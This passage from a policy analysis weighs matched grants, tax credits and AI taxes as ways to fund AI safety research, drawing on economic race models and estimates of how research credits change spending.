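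The UK government's Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme is the better model for a true match, though it has no particular focus on safety. Its commercial track ordinarily pays up to 50 percent of a project's costs. It will consider paying up to 70 percent if the project would not proceed at a lower rate, the applicant asks for the minimum necessary, and the result brings wide benefits with enforceable access for others. The company's share must come from private sources, so it can't use one public subsidy to match another. Projects without a commercial benefit to the applicant may receive up to 100 percent.

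A safety fund could adopt these terms almost unchanged. In the earlier example, the developer would get half the cost of the interpretability project if officials believed the project would not happen otherwise. The theoretical work would need the non-commercial track. Some British competitions also vary the rate by firm size, paying up to 70 percent of a small firm's costs and 50 percent of a large one's.

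The closest American proposal is a Federation of American Scientists memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It recommends that the White House name interpretability a priority in its national plan for AI research, and that Congress then fund agencies such as the National Science Foundation. The agencies could use grants, prizes, tax credits or promises to buy a working product. The memo does not recommend one of these tools over the others or propose a matching rate.

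It also recommends research agreements in which agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups attack systems meant for high-stakes uses and then study the weaknesses they find. The government would contribute knowledge of national security threats that the others lack, and the companies would contribute their models. This in-kind matching may suit a rich developer better than cash, because the developer can't buy access to classified expertise.

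The memo proposes tax credits for companies that adopt interpretable AI, but acknowledges that ranking models by interpretability may be premature. Such a credit would depend on that ranking, whereas a grant panel only has to judge whether a proposed study is worth doing, which experts can do while the measures are still poor.

### Grants on top of credits

Governments that already give research credits would add grants to them, and the two can reinforce or duplicate each other. If the $10 million project in the earlier example qualifies for a 25 percent credit and a one-for-one grant, and the company may claim the credit on its own half of the spending, the company pays $7.5 million with the credit alone, $5 million with the grant alone and $3.75 million with both.

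| Worth of the project to the company | Credit alone | Grant alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| $6 million | no | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| $4 million | no | no | goes ahead |
| $3 million | no | no | no |

The $8 million project would go ahead with the credit alone, so the grant is a windfall. The $6 million project would go ahead with the grant alone, so the credit on the company's half is a windfall. Only the $4 million project needs both. An agency giving grants in a country with a generous credit should therefore look for projects that are further from paying for themselves. If it funds the same sort of work as before, it should expect its grants to produce less additional research.

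There is also reason to expect more additionality from grants to small firms than from grants to the largest developers. A large developer can usually raise money for any project it expects to be worth more than it costs, so the agency has to find projects that the company has rejected on their merits. A start-up may lack the cash for a project that it expects to be worth the cost. A grant paid during the work can get that project started, but a credit that the firm can use only once it makes a profit cannot.

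### Bad choices, slow decisions and likely winners

Critics of grants doubt that officials can pick good research. The Alignment Project partly addresses this by using outside experts, but the field is small, so the experts and the applicants overlap. The UK AI Security Institute lists Bengio, whose non-profit won a grant, among the expert advisers. The institute's rules required it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and nothing suggests that his role affected the award. A larger program would still often face this problem, because few people can judge this work and many of them want funding for their own.

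A tax credit avoids favoritism by officials, which is an advantage when a company's private gain is a good guide to the value of the research. Private gain is a poor guide for safety research, so the choice between a matched grant and a credit is between reviewers who can make mistakes and companies known to favor research that benefits them.

Reviewers may also pick the projects most likely to succeed, which are often the ones that would have found money anyway. The Alignment Project's criteria tend to favor such projects by rewarding feasible plans and teams with a track record, and the institute warned that applicants without evidence of relevant experience were less likely to win. Asking applicants whether the research would happen without the grant helps, but they all know which answer favors their application. Officials could ask for harder evidence, such as the company's existing research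 budget and whether it has already hired the staff.

Grant funders could also check afterwards whether their money led to research that would not have happened otherwise. The Alignment Project, for example, turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. If most of those went ahead with other money, its grants to similar projects probably added little research. Comparing projects just above and just below the cutoff would be a fairer test, because the two groups should be similar. A tax credit open to every eligible company leaves no near misses to compare, so its effect is harder to measure.

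The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* page lists 5 to 19 November 2025 as the planned dates for decisions, eight to ten weeks after the application deadline and about sixteen weeks after the launch. The Challenge Fund aimed for about the same wait between application and decision. A company using a tax credit could start the same day. A ten-week wait seems tolerable for a project lasting a year or more. The lack of a second round is a more serious problem, because a lab deciding whether to hire five researchers for several years can plan around a ten-year credit, but hardly around a fund that opened once.

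Grants also take a lot of work from both applicants and reviewers. If each of the 740 or so unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project spent three days on the form, together they spent about ten working years. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told applicants to its *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* competition to expect a 10 percent chance of success. Short first-stage forms reduce this work, and the Alignment Project asked for only a few pages before its shortlist. But reviewers must still read every proposal, and a fund ten times the size would need many more reviewers from the same small pool of experts that safety research draws on.

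## The case against subsidizing AI companies

Tax credits for safety research and matched grants to developers would both send public money to the companies that build AI. Some people think those companies should pay for safety themselves. Others worry that subsidies would make a risky industry more profitable and therefore larger. A narrower objection is that tax officials can't judge safety research. People who object only to the tax officials' role could still support grants chosen by experts, while those who think the companies should pay would reject grants to them too but might accept public money for universities.

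### Who should pay

Many governments apply the polluter-pays principle in environmental policy, so a factory that pollutes a river has to pay for the cleanup. By the same reasoning, a company that trains a model capable of helping someone make a weapon should pay for the tests and safeguards. A subsidy would make the public fund that work when it already bears most of the danger. The leading developers also take in billions of dollars a year, although several of them still lose money. Their revenue strengthens the case against a subsidy, but the principle doesn't depend on it, since a polluter with little money also owes the cleanup.

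Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, make a related argument for taxing the industry. They point out that the people who bear AI's costs, such as residents near data centers and workers whom AI replaces, are usually not the ones who profit. They say the same of catastrophic risk, since a few companies keep the gains from frontier development while the danger falls on everyone, including future generations.

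The best answer to the fairness objection is that safety research often protects people from other companies' models too. But by the polluter-pays principle, those companies should pay for that protection, whereas a credit out of general tax revenue makes taxpayers pay for it. Suppose a company's $10 million interpretability project would prevent $6 million of expected harm from its own models and another $14 million from the models of four rivals that copy the published results. Under that principle, the company should pay for its own share and the rivals for theirs, for example through a levy on all five developers that funds whoever does the project.

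### Paying a company or charging it

The economic objection does not depend on fairness. Suppose a $10 million safety project is worth $4 million to a developer and would cut the expected harm its models cause other people from $40 million to $30 million a year. The government could pay the developer $7 million for doing the project or charge it $7 million for not doing it.

| Policy | Developer's gain if it does the project | Developer's gain if it doesn't | Advantage of doing it |
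|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$6 million | $0 | −$6 million |
| $7 million subsidy | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| $7 million charge | −$6 million | −$7 million | $1 million |

The subsidy and the charge give the developer the same reason to do the project, but the developer ends up $7 million richer under the subsidy, which affects how many companies enter or stay in the business. With ten developers, either policy cuts the expected harm from $400 million to $300 million. But the subsidy raises each developer's profit by $1 million, which could attract companies that would otherwise have made a small loss. If four more enter, the expected harm rises to $420 million, more than before the subsidy. The charge lowers profits, so some developers might leave.

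This argument comes from the economics of pollution, and it probably has less force at the frontier of AI. Training a leading model costs so much that a credit of $10 million, as in Haykel's example, would hardly decide whether a company enters. It would matter more if the credit were much larger or if many small developers could claim it. (Whether cheaper safety research makes the existing companies race harder is a separate question.)

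A bigger problem is that a credit rewards only spending. If the government could charge companies for the risk they create, companies would have a reason to reduce that risk in any way that works, including delaying a release, restricting access to a model or not building it. Under a 25 percent credit, a company that spends $100 million on safety research collects $25 million even if it then releases a dangerous model, and it gets nothing extra for deciding against the release.

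### What tax officials can judge

Tax officials are good at checking how much a company spent, but Narotzki doubts their expertise in AI, which they would need to judge whether an experiment made a model safer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and legitimate safety research can advance capability.

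Faivre and Cen consider the tax system a good way to govern AI. Tax authorities already have auditors and records for many of these companies, and companies know how to file and pay. These advantages help with quantities such as profits or electricity use, but not much with deciding what counts as safety research. Faivre and Cen warn that tax credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks would be harder to define and enforce, and that companies might game them.

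An expert agency could certify each claim so that officials wouldn't need to understand the science. But to prevent abuse, including the relabeling of ordinary work as safety research, the agency would have to examine every project closely, which is much of what a grant panel does.

### The 2013 cybersecurity review

The US government considered a similar question in February 2013, when President Obama ordered the creation of the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of standards for companies that run critical infrastructure such as power grids. He also asked the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury to recommend incentives for companies to adopt it. As with AI safety, the government worried that companies were spending too little on protection that also benefited the public.

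The Department of Commerce's *Discussion of Recommendations to the President on Incentives for Critical Infrastructure* recommended no further consideration of tax incentives. Companies liked tax credits, but officials doubted that credits would change their behavior. The companies and trade groups that commented disagreed about which tax incentive would work, and some commenters thought the savings would be too small to matter to large companies. Research credits work over the long term, and officials had little evidence that one would persuade a company to join the critical infrastructure program soon. Commerce also could not estimate the cost of tax incentives without knowing how many companies would claim them.

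The Department of Homeland Security's *Incentives Study Analytic Report* (2013) compared the options more systematically, assessing whether each incentive would work, whether it would waste money and who would pay. It put tax incentives in the second tier for effectiveness, below grants and below letting regulated utilities recover their security costs from customers. One reason was that a tax incentive pays a company back only after it has spent the money.

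DHS also worried that companies might choose methods that weren't cost-effective if someone else was paying, and that the government might overpay companies already near the frontier of good security. Grants and the recovery of costs from customers addressed both problems best. DHS cited estimates that research credits return between about 30 cents and $2 of benefit for each dollar of cost.

Grants did much worse on equity. DHS considered incentives more equitable when they cost taxpayers little, and it found that taxpayers would bear most or all of the cost of both grants and tax incentives. Its analysis therefore gives some support to choosing grants over credits, but it is not evidence against the view that companies should pay.

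The Treasury Department's *Summary Report to the President on Cybersecurity Incentives* sets out principles that are useful for judging a safety credit. Ideally, an incentive should match the size of the underinvestment, be cost-effective, adapt to new information, avoid duplicating other incentives and lead companies to spend their own money. The 25 percent credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation meets the last principle, since a company would still pay most of the cost of any extra research. It does worse on the others, since it subsidizes privacy and alignment work at the same rate, fixes that rate for ten years and doesn't specify how it would combine with the general research credit.

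National Law Review's *White House and Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Float Incentives* (2013) lists the eight areas for incentives that the three reports suggested, and tax incentives are not among them. Grants are, but the idea was to give companies that adopted the standards preference for existing federal grants. The reports were not final policy, as Hunton's *Obama Administration Releases Incentive Reports on Cybersecurity* (2013) points out. In 2024 a White House advisory committee did recommend tax incentives for infrastructure companies that improve their cybersecurity, according to CyberMaterial's *White House Cyber Tax Incentives* (2024).

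The review is an imperfect precedent because it examined how to get companies to adopt known practices quickly, whereas a safety credit is meant to pay for finding out what works. Commerce's complaint that research credits are slow therefore matters less here, unless dangerous AI is expected within a few years. The worries about cost and about paying companies that are already ahead still apply, since the most likely claimants already do safety research.

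### Taxing AI instead

People who think the companies should pay often prefer a tax. In theory, a government would set the tax equal to the harm that each additional unit of an activity causes to others. Faivre and Cen accept that governments usually can't calculate this harm for AI, and they call estimates of a catastrophe's probability and expected harm inherently speculative. They argue that a government could deliberately set the tax low and still raise useful revenue.

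Nobody can measure the risk directly, so the government would have to tax something else. A tax on tokens would fall on the use of AI but miss much of the training of new models. A tax on the computing that companies buy from data centers would cover both, but large companies might avoid it by building their own data centers. The government could prevent that by also taxing the computing that companies do for themselves.

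Economists also ask who ends up paying a tax, which they call its incidence. An AI company could pass the cost to its customers, including smaller firms. Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective tax can work this way, because higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity. That is a good reply when the harm grows with use, as with electricity demand, but a weaker one when much of the danger comes from a powerful model existing at all, since a company might train the same model for fewer customers.

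The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips used for AI, should fund safety research. Gan notes that he raises the question on the last page of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), and he raised it again in an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB 2026). The paper calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger came within two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the scenarios Jones models, at least 1 percent is justified even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, 1 percent is roughly $300 billion a year.

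Jones estimates how much society should be willing to spend, regardless of who pays. A 1 percent tax on $100 billion of chips would raise $1 billion from the industry if sales held up. By comparison, Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 fiscal year. They add that the revenue from a chip tax would go to a particular purpose only if a law earmarked it. As a precedent, they cite the fees that tobacco companies pay to help fund their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration.

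A chip tax would not by itself favor safety research, because safety researchers use the same chips as other AI researchers and would face the same price increase. Any advantage for safety would have to come from how the government spent the revenue. Exempting safety research from the tax would require officials to distinguish it from other AI research, which they find hard. Spending the revenue on grants would avoid that problem.

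Governments could instead require companies to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan also models what happens when a regulator makes a lab with a fixed amount of computing do more safety work. The computing can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays better models. In his baseline, the loss is smaller if it comes from customers, provided they can use the chips that capability research frees once development is finished. When he uses one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, which show it spending more heavily on research, the loss is smaller if it comes from capability research. The model rests on assumed risks, but it illustrates that a subsidy can't create more chips in the short run, so a company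 that does more safety work has to do less of something else, whoever pays.

### The advocates' reply

Advocates of credits can accept much of this and still reply that a tax or a mandate isn't politically feasible. That was a strong point in early 2025, but Faivre and Cen point out that a tax, like a credit, can pass the Senate through reconciliation. The obstacle is finding the votes and a president who would sign the bill. Politicians have become somewhat more willing to tax the industry. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have made federal proposals, and Virginia's legislators have approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. A tax on electricity use, however, is very different from a tax on catastrophic risk.

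The reply that a tax would burden only American companies depends on what the government taxes. If it taxes computing done in the United States, companies may move the work abroad, which economists call leakage. If it taxes AI services sold to American customers, foreign sellers pay too, as they already do under other countries' taxes on digital services. A tax on sales is harder to escape by moving abroad, but it misses much of the training, which is closer to the source of the danger.

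Most of these disagreements are about facts. Nobody knows whether a tax could pass, how much computing would move elsewhere, or how much new research a credit would fund. People also disagree about values, namely whether it is wrong to make taxpayers pay companies to reduce a danger the companies create, and how much extra danger to accept to avoid doing so. If everyone agreed that no tax could pass for five years and that a credit would fund some useful research in the meantime, a strict believer in the polluter-pays principle would still reject the credit. Someone who cared only about reducing the risk would probably accept it, unless passing the credit made a later tax less likely, which is another question of fact.

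Funding the credit with a levy on AI developers would avoid much of the dispute. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million into a fund, which pays a 25 percent credit on their combined $200 million of safety research. A developer that spends $40 million on safety research breaks even, one that spends $80 million gains $10 million, and one that spends nothing loses $10 million. Taxpayers pay nothing, and the industry as a whole gets no richer. Officials would still have to decide what counts as safety research, and Congress would have to vote for a tax, which advocates of a credit hoped to avoid.

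## Whether cheaper safety research makes AI safer

A safety credit is worth having only if more safety research makes AI safer, and it might not. Suppose a company won't release a new model until it puts the chance of a serious accident below 1 percent, and getting there takes a year. If a subsidy pays for better research that gets the company there in eight months, and it releases the model four months early, an accident is as likely as before. The company has used the whole benefit to release sooner. It could also drop another precaution, such as a limited first release, because the new safeguards seem to make it unnecessary. Economists call this offsetting behavior, as when drivers go faster because their cars have better brakes.

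Customers gain from an earlier release, but the subsidy hasn't reduced the danger. Nobody has observed whether subsidized AI companies behave this way, because no government is known to have given them a safety credit. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models of AI development. These models use largely assumed numbers, but they help show what the answer depends on.

### When cheaper computing makes a race more dangerous

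*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies racing to develop a powerful AI system. Each company buys computing power and divides it between capability ("performance" in the paper) and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total capability, so a company with twice the capability of its only rival has a two-in-three chance of winning. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody collects it and every company may bear a further loss.

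If a company uses *C* units of computing for capability and *S* units for safety, its capability *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *C*ᵝ

*s* = *A* × *S*ᵅ ÷ *p*ᶿ

Safety, *s*, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 10 percent chance of causing one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the company is. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and capability respond to more computing. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is zero, a powerful system is no harder to make safe than a weak one.

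Jensen and colleagues find that, when the companies are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose cheaper chips lead every company to double the computing it uses for both safety and capability. This multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 to the power (α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. The odds improve by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 but worsen by 16 percent if θ is 1.5, because the extra capability undoes more safety than the extra safety work provides. In that second case, a tax on chips would make the race safer, and a subsidy would have the opposite effect.

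This result is about computing in general, so it applies most directly to the general research credit and to the broader version that OpenAI wants. It comes from solving the model at many combinations of values, because the equations are too complicated for a general proof. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves with computing on some benchmarks, but acknowledge that researchers have studied this far less than how capability scales.

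### Subsidizing only the careful company

Governments might prefer to subsidize the companies that take safety most seriously. In this model, a large enough subsidy to a single company can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can use its cheap computing for safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. If the company also gains from having more capable AI sooner, it has a reason to keep advancing its AI even without rivals.

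Smaller subsidies can do harm. Suppose two labs have similar ability, but one is slightly more careful. If the careful lab gets cheaper computing, it pulls a little ahead, and its rival cuts safety to catch up. The careful lab may not add enough safety to make up for that cut. If the less careful lab had received the subsidy instead, it would have been under less pressure to cut safety, and the careful lab would not have sacrificed as much safety to compete.

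The answer changes when the rival is much more careless. A company that thinks safety takes almost no effort presumably does little safety work already, so it has little left to cut, and which company wins matters more. In the model, once the two companies' beliefs about the difficulty of safety differ enough, it is always better to subsidize the careful one than its rival by the same amount. This holds only if only the winner can cause a disaster.

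It also depends on what "careful" means. If the careful company is instead the one that would lose more in a disaster, Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the less careful company is often better. A government would struggle to tell these two kinds of caution apart.

Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would not require companies to pass an audit.

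### A credit for safety computing alone

A safety credit makes only *S* cheaper. Jensen and colleagues don't study this case, but it can be worked out from their formulas. Suppose two identical companies compete for a $10 billion prize, with α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1, and a disaster costs them nothing beyond the prize. Suppose also that without a credit each company has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. Each company then does best by spending $810 million on capability computing and about $203 million on safety computing.

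The government now introduces a 25 percent credit for safety computing. The amounts below are before the credit.

| | No credit | Credit, if capability spending stayed the same | Credit, after companies adjust capability spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety computing per company | $203 million | $253 million | $253 million |
| Capability computing per company | $810 million | $810 million | $841 million |
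| Chance of a disaster | 19.0% | 17.3% | 17.6% |

Each company does about a quarter more safety work but also 4 percent more capability work. Capability work increases partly because a disaster is less likely to destroy the prize, which makes winning the race worth more, and partly because a company with better safeguards loses less by pushing capability further. The faster development cancels about a sixth of the benefit.

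If θ is 2, so that safety gets harder more quickly as capability grows, the offset is larger. The credit would cut the chance of a disaster from the same 19 percent to 17.1 percent if companies left their capability spending alone. But they raise it by 5 percent, so the chance falls only to 17.9 percent, and more than two fifths of the benefit is lost.

The credit still helps in both cases. To cancel the benefit, companies would have to increase capability computing by about 25 percent if θ is 1, or about 13 percent if θ is 2. A harder race or a different prize could change these figures, but the net effect on safety would still depend on how much capability work grows for each extra unit of safety work, and how much safety that growth undoes.

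The example leaves out companies that are short of cash. Each company collects about $63 million in credits, of which $51 million is windfall. If a start-up with limited funds spent that windfall on capability, its capability computing would rise by another 6 percent. If both companies did so, the chance of a disaster would be about 18.0 percent, and the credit would lose roughly two fifths of its benefit even with θ at 1.

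Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market. Up to a critical size, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, they expect to lose from it but race anyway, because no company would do better by holding back alone. The effect of extra resources on the danger reverses at the critical size, so the same increase could make AGI safer in one industry and more dangerous in another.

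Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending toward speed. A credit that helped more developers stay in the race could therefore raise the danger even if each of them used the money honestly. (At the frontier, as noted earlier, a modest credit would hardly decide whether a company stays.)

### When a developer's customers also pay for safety

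A credit can also replace safety work that somebody else would have done. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Agencies therefore have a reason to train the model further themselves, and the provider has a reason to improve it because it can charge more for a safer model.

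In Tsoy's model, safety investment means collecting examples and training the model on them. A client's own examples suit its business better than the provider's, so *n* examples from the provider are worth only *n*^ρ of the client's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each client also has a level *k* at which one more example would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Two simple formulas follow:

- client's own investment = the larger of 0 and *k* − *n*^ρ
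- total investment in the client's model = the larger of *k* and *n*^ρ

Suppose *k* is 1,000 and the provider's examples are worth 600 to each client. Each client then adds 400 of its own. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 800, each client adds only 200, and the total is still 1,000. The subsidy makes the clients' models safer only if it raises the provider's contribution above 1,000, the total each client would have reached anyway.

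Tsoy's formulas also show how much each side responds to a subsidy. The table below assumes that ρ is 0.5 and that the cost of accidents falls with the square root of total investment.

| Subsidy | Provider's contribution | Client's own investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 25% to the provider | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 40% to the provider | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50% to the provider | 1,076 | 0 | 1,076 |
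| 25% to the clients | 450 | 761 | 1,211 |

A 25 percent subsidy to the provider does not raise the total, while the same subsidy to its clients raises it by 21 percent. The provider invests less when its clients are subsidized because they pay it partly to spare them safety work, and the subsidy makes that work cheaper for them to do themselves.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would give its credit only to frontier developers, who are usually the providers. If Tsoy is right about the ordinary failures of AI products, a moderate credit could mainly save their customers money rather than make AI safer. That saving has some value, because the provider does the work once for all its customers. Tsoy also finds that providers may invest too little because they must share the gains with customers, and that a subsidy might help.

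Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The displacement would probably be weaker for catastrophic risks, since a travel agency has little reason or ability to study whether a model could escape human control. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement when he analyzes safety rules, which probably makes them look better relative to subsidies than they would be in practice. His main model has only one provider, so it leaves out the possibility that a subsidy could speed up a race between developers.

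### Where the extra computing comes from

The $10 billion prize example assumes that each company can buy as much computing as it wants. In practice, a lab's supply of chips is fixed in the short run. That makes a speedup less likely, but the effect on safety still depends on what the lab gives up.

In Gan's allocation model, a lab initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumes that it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, and that the chance of losing control of AI along the way is 75 percent. He also assumes that safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger.

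If the lab takes computing from customers, it reaches each level of capability on schedule and knows more about safety when it gets there. If it takes computing from capability research, each level arrives later, which leaves more time to learn. The lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, but in Gan's baseline the extra learning matters more. Moving a small amount of computing from capability research to safety reduces the total danger 25 percent more than moving the same amount from customers does. (Customers can still be the better source once lost service is counted, as described earlier.)

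Raising the safety share from 5 to about 15 percent at the customers' expense cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, when the most danger is still ahead, the chance falls to 51 percent at the same cost to customers.

These gains depend on safety research being productive. Gan shows that if a lab learns nothing from its safety research, moving computing into that research from capability research can increase the danger, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level of capability. Subsidizing poor safety research could therefore do harm even if no company races faster.

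Gan assumes that a regulator sets the shares, but a subsidized company would choose them itself. Anthropic's registration statement describes a strategy that puts frontier research first, and Gan infers from it that the company values computing used for research above the revenue that computing would earn from customers. A company like that would presumably take most of its extra safety computing from customers rather than from capability research.

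Gan's formulas also show that reaching dangerous capabilities slightly sooner can cancel nearly all the benefit of a large increase in safety research. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the rest has diminishing returns. Suppose a lab would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months. With the 5 percent share, its safety knowledge by then cuts the danger at that level to 36 percent of what it would be with no such knowledge. With the 10 percent share, the figure is 29 percent, but it rises to 32 percent if the lab gets there one month sooner and to 35 percent if it gets there two months sooner.

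### Safety work that also advances capability

Some safety work directly speeds up AI development, as training with human feedback did. Finding out why a model makes mistakes may also help its developer build a better one.

Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work and asks what a regulator loses by fixing how a lab divides its computing before learning which version is true. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best rule for that version. In the versions where it does, the gap reaches 5.9 points in his main case. A lab can then move computing out of capability research with less delay, so a regulator who knew the true version would have moved more of it into safety. Gan finds that knowing whether safety work advances capability is worth more than knowing whether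 it is productive.

In Gan's model, a regulator can turn the faster progress into more safety research. A tax credit doesn't require the company to do this. If a subsidized project speeds up development of its next AI model by two months, the company can release that model two months sooner. The public has then paid for a faster release as well as for safety, even though the company did real safety research and didn't relabel other work.

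A credit that excluded every project that might improve capability would probably rule out some of the best safety research. But a government could reasonably subsidize these projects less, because companies already have a commercial reason to fund them and faster development may offset some of their safety benefit.

### Whether better safety research could slow the race

Better safety research might instead make it easier for companies to hold back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. A disaster could end both companies' profits, but only if the leading company's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. The companies can race at full speed or keep to the pace at which safety knowledge advances.

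Faster progress in safety makes it easier for the companies to keep to the safe pace, because they give up less growth by doing so. This is an argument for publicly funded research whose results every company can use. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can develop AI, racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning neither company would gain by being the only one to slow down.

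Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies are more likely to race when getting ahead of safety knowledge is less dangerous. Research that limits the damage when a company goes too fast, such as better ways to contain a misbehaving model, therefore makes going too fast more attractive, while research on how to build more capable systems safely lets companies move faster safely. Containment research could still be worth funding, but some of its benefit would probably be lost to racing.

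*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence about the race itself. Players chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. A rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted that the player would choose unsafe development in the next, while the player's own previous choice predicted very little. This fits the step in Jensen and colleagues' argument where a company cuts safety because its rival has pulled ahead. It is weak evidence about real companies, which have far more at stake than players in a simple game.

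Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models a race among three labs, starting from the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making every lab put 25 percent of its computing into safety, five times the starting share, cuts the chance to 53.6 percent. A common limit on how much computing each lab may put into capability research cuts it to 4.1 percent, but stretches the 18 months to 69. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions. Still, a 25 percent credit would be very unlikely to raise safety research fivefold, so on these assumptions it could not come close to replacing limits on speed.

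### The missing measurement

In all four models where companies choose between safety and speed, or between racing and pausing, the value of safety spending depends on the pace of development. In Jensen and colleagues' model and in Gan's, more productive safety work reduces the danger if capability stays on its previous path. Neither shows how far a real company would depart from that path if its safety research became cheaper.

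Nobody appears to have measured whether cheaper safety research makes AI safer. Economists have estimated how research spending responds to the price of research, but a government would also need to know how much capability work a company adds for each extra dollar of safety work. In the example with the $10 billion prize, the credit did some good if capability computing rose by 4 percent and none if it rose by 25 percent. Nobody has reliable estimates of θ either, so the increase in capability computing at which the benefit disappears is also uncertain.

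Companies don't yet keep the records that would settle the question. Gan reports that Anthropic put about 6 percent of its research computing into safety in one week of 2026, an estimate that relied on best-effort labels. A legislature that adopted a credit could require claimants to report each year how they divided their computing among safety research, capability research and customers, starting with the years before the credit. If capability computing then grew faster at claimants than at similar companies that didn't claim, that would be the first real evidence of offsetting, although fast-growing companies might be the most likely to claim.

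## How much additional research a credit buys

Economists have spent decades measuring how ordinary research credits change research spending, mostly at firms quite unlike AI developers. They usually report an elasticity, the percentage by which a firm's research spending rises when its user cost of research falls by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent fall in that cost raises research spending by 2 percent.

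A 25 percent credit cuts the user cost by a quarter, from 79 cents to about 59 cents on the dollar in the earlier example. If *R* is what a company would spend without the credit, *c* is the credit rate and *e* is the elasticity, then

research spending with the credit = *R* × (1 − *c*)⁻ᵉ

new research per dollar of credit = (1 − (1 − *c*)ᵉ) ÷ *c*

For a company that would spend $40 million on safety research anyway, a 25 percent volume-based credit has these effects:

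| Elasticity | Spending with the credit | New research | Credit paid | New research per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $41.2 million | $1.2 million | $10.3 million | $0.11 |
| 0.5 | $46.2 million | $6.2 million | $11.5 million | $0.54 |
| 1 | $53.3 million | $13.3 million | $13.3 million | $1.00 |
| 1.6 | $63.4 million | $23.4 million | $15.8 million | $1.48 |
| 2.6 | $84.5 million | $44.5 million | $21.1 million | $2.11 |

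At an elasticity of 1, the company still spends $40 million of its own money and the government pays for all the additional research. Below 1, the company spends less of its own money, so some of the public money replaces private money. In the first section, the company that raised its spending from $40 million to $50 million had an elasticity of about 0.8, and the one that raised it from $40 million to $43 million had an elasticity of about 0.25.

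These figures compare the credit with no credit. If the safety credit replaced the general one, the user cost would fall by only about 18 percent, because the company would give up the 8.2 percent it already gets.

### Estimates from general research credits

*Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002) examines changes in the tax treatment of research in nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997. It finds that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised research spending by about 1 percent at first and about 10 percent in the long run. The short-run figure matters more to someone who expects dangerous AI within three years.

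Rao (2016) found a much faster response in *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, using confidential US corporate tax returns from 1981 to 1991. She used changes in tax law to separate the effect of the credit from other reasons for a firm to spend more. A 10 percent fall in the user cost of research raised the average firm's ratio of research spending to sales by about 20 percent in the short run. Firms responded largely by increasing spending that qualified for the credit, and some of that increase may be relabeling.

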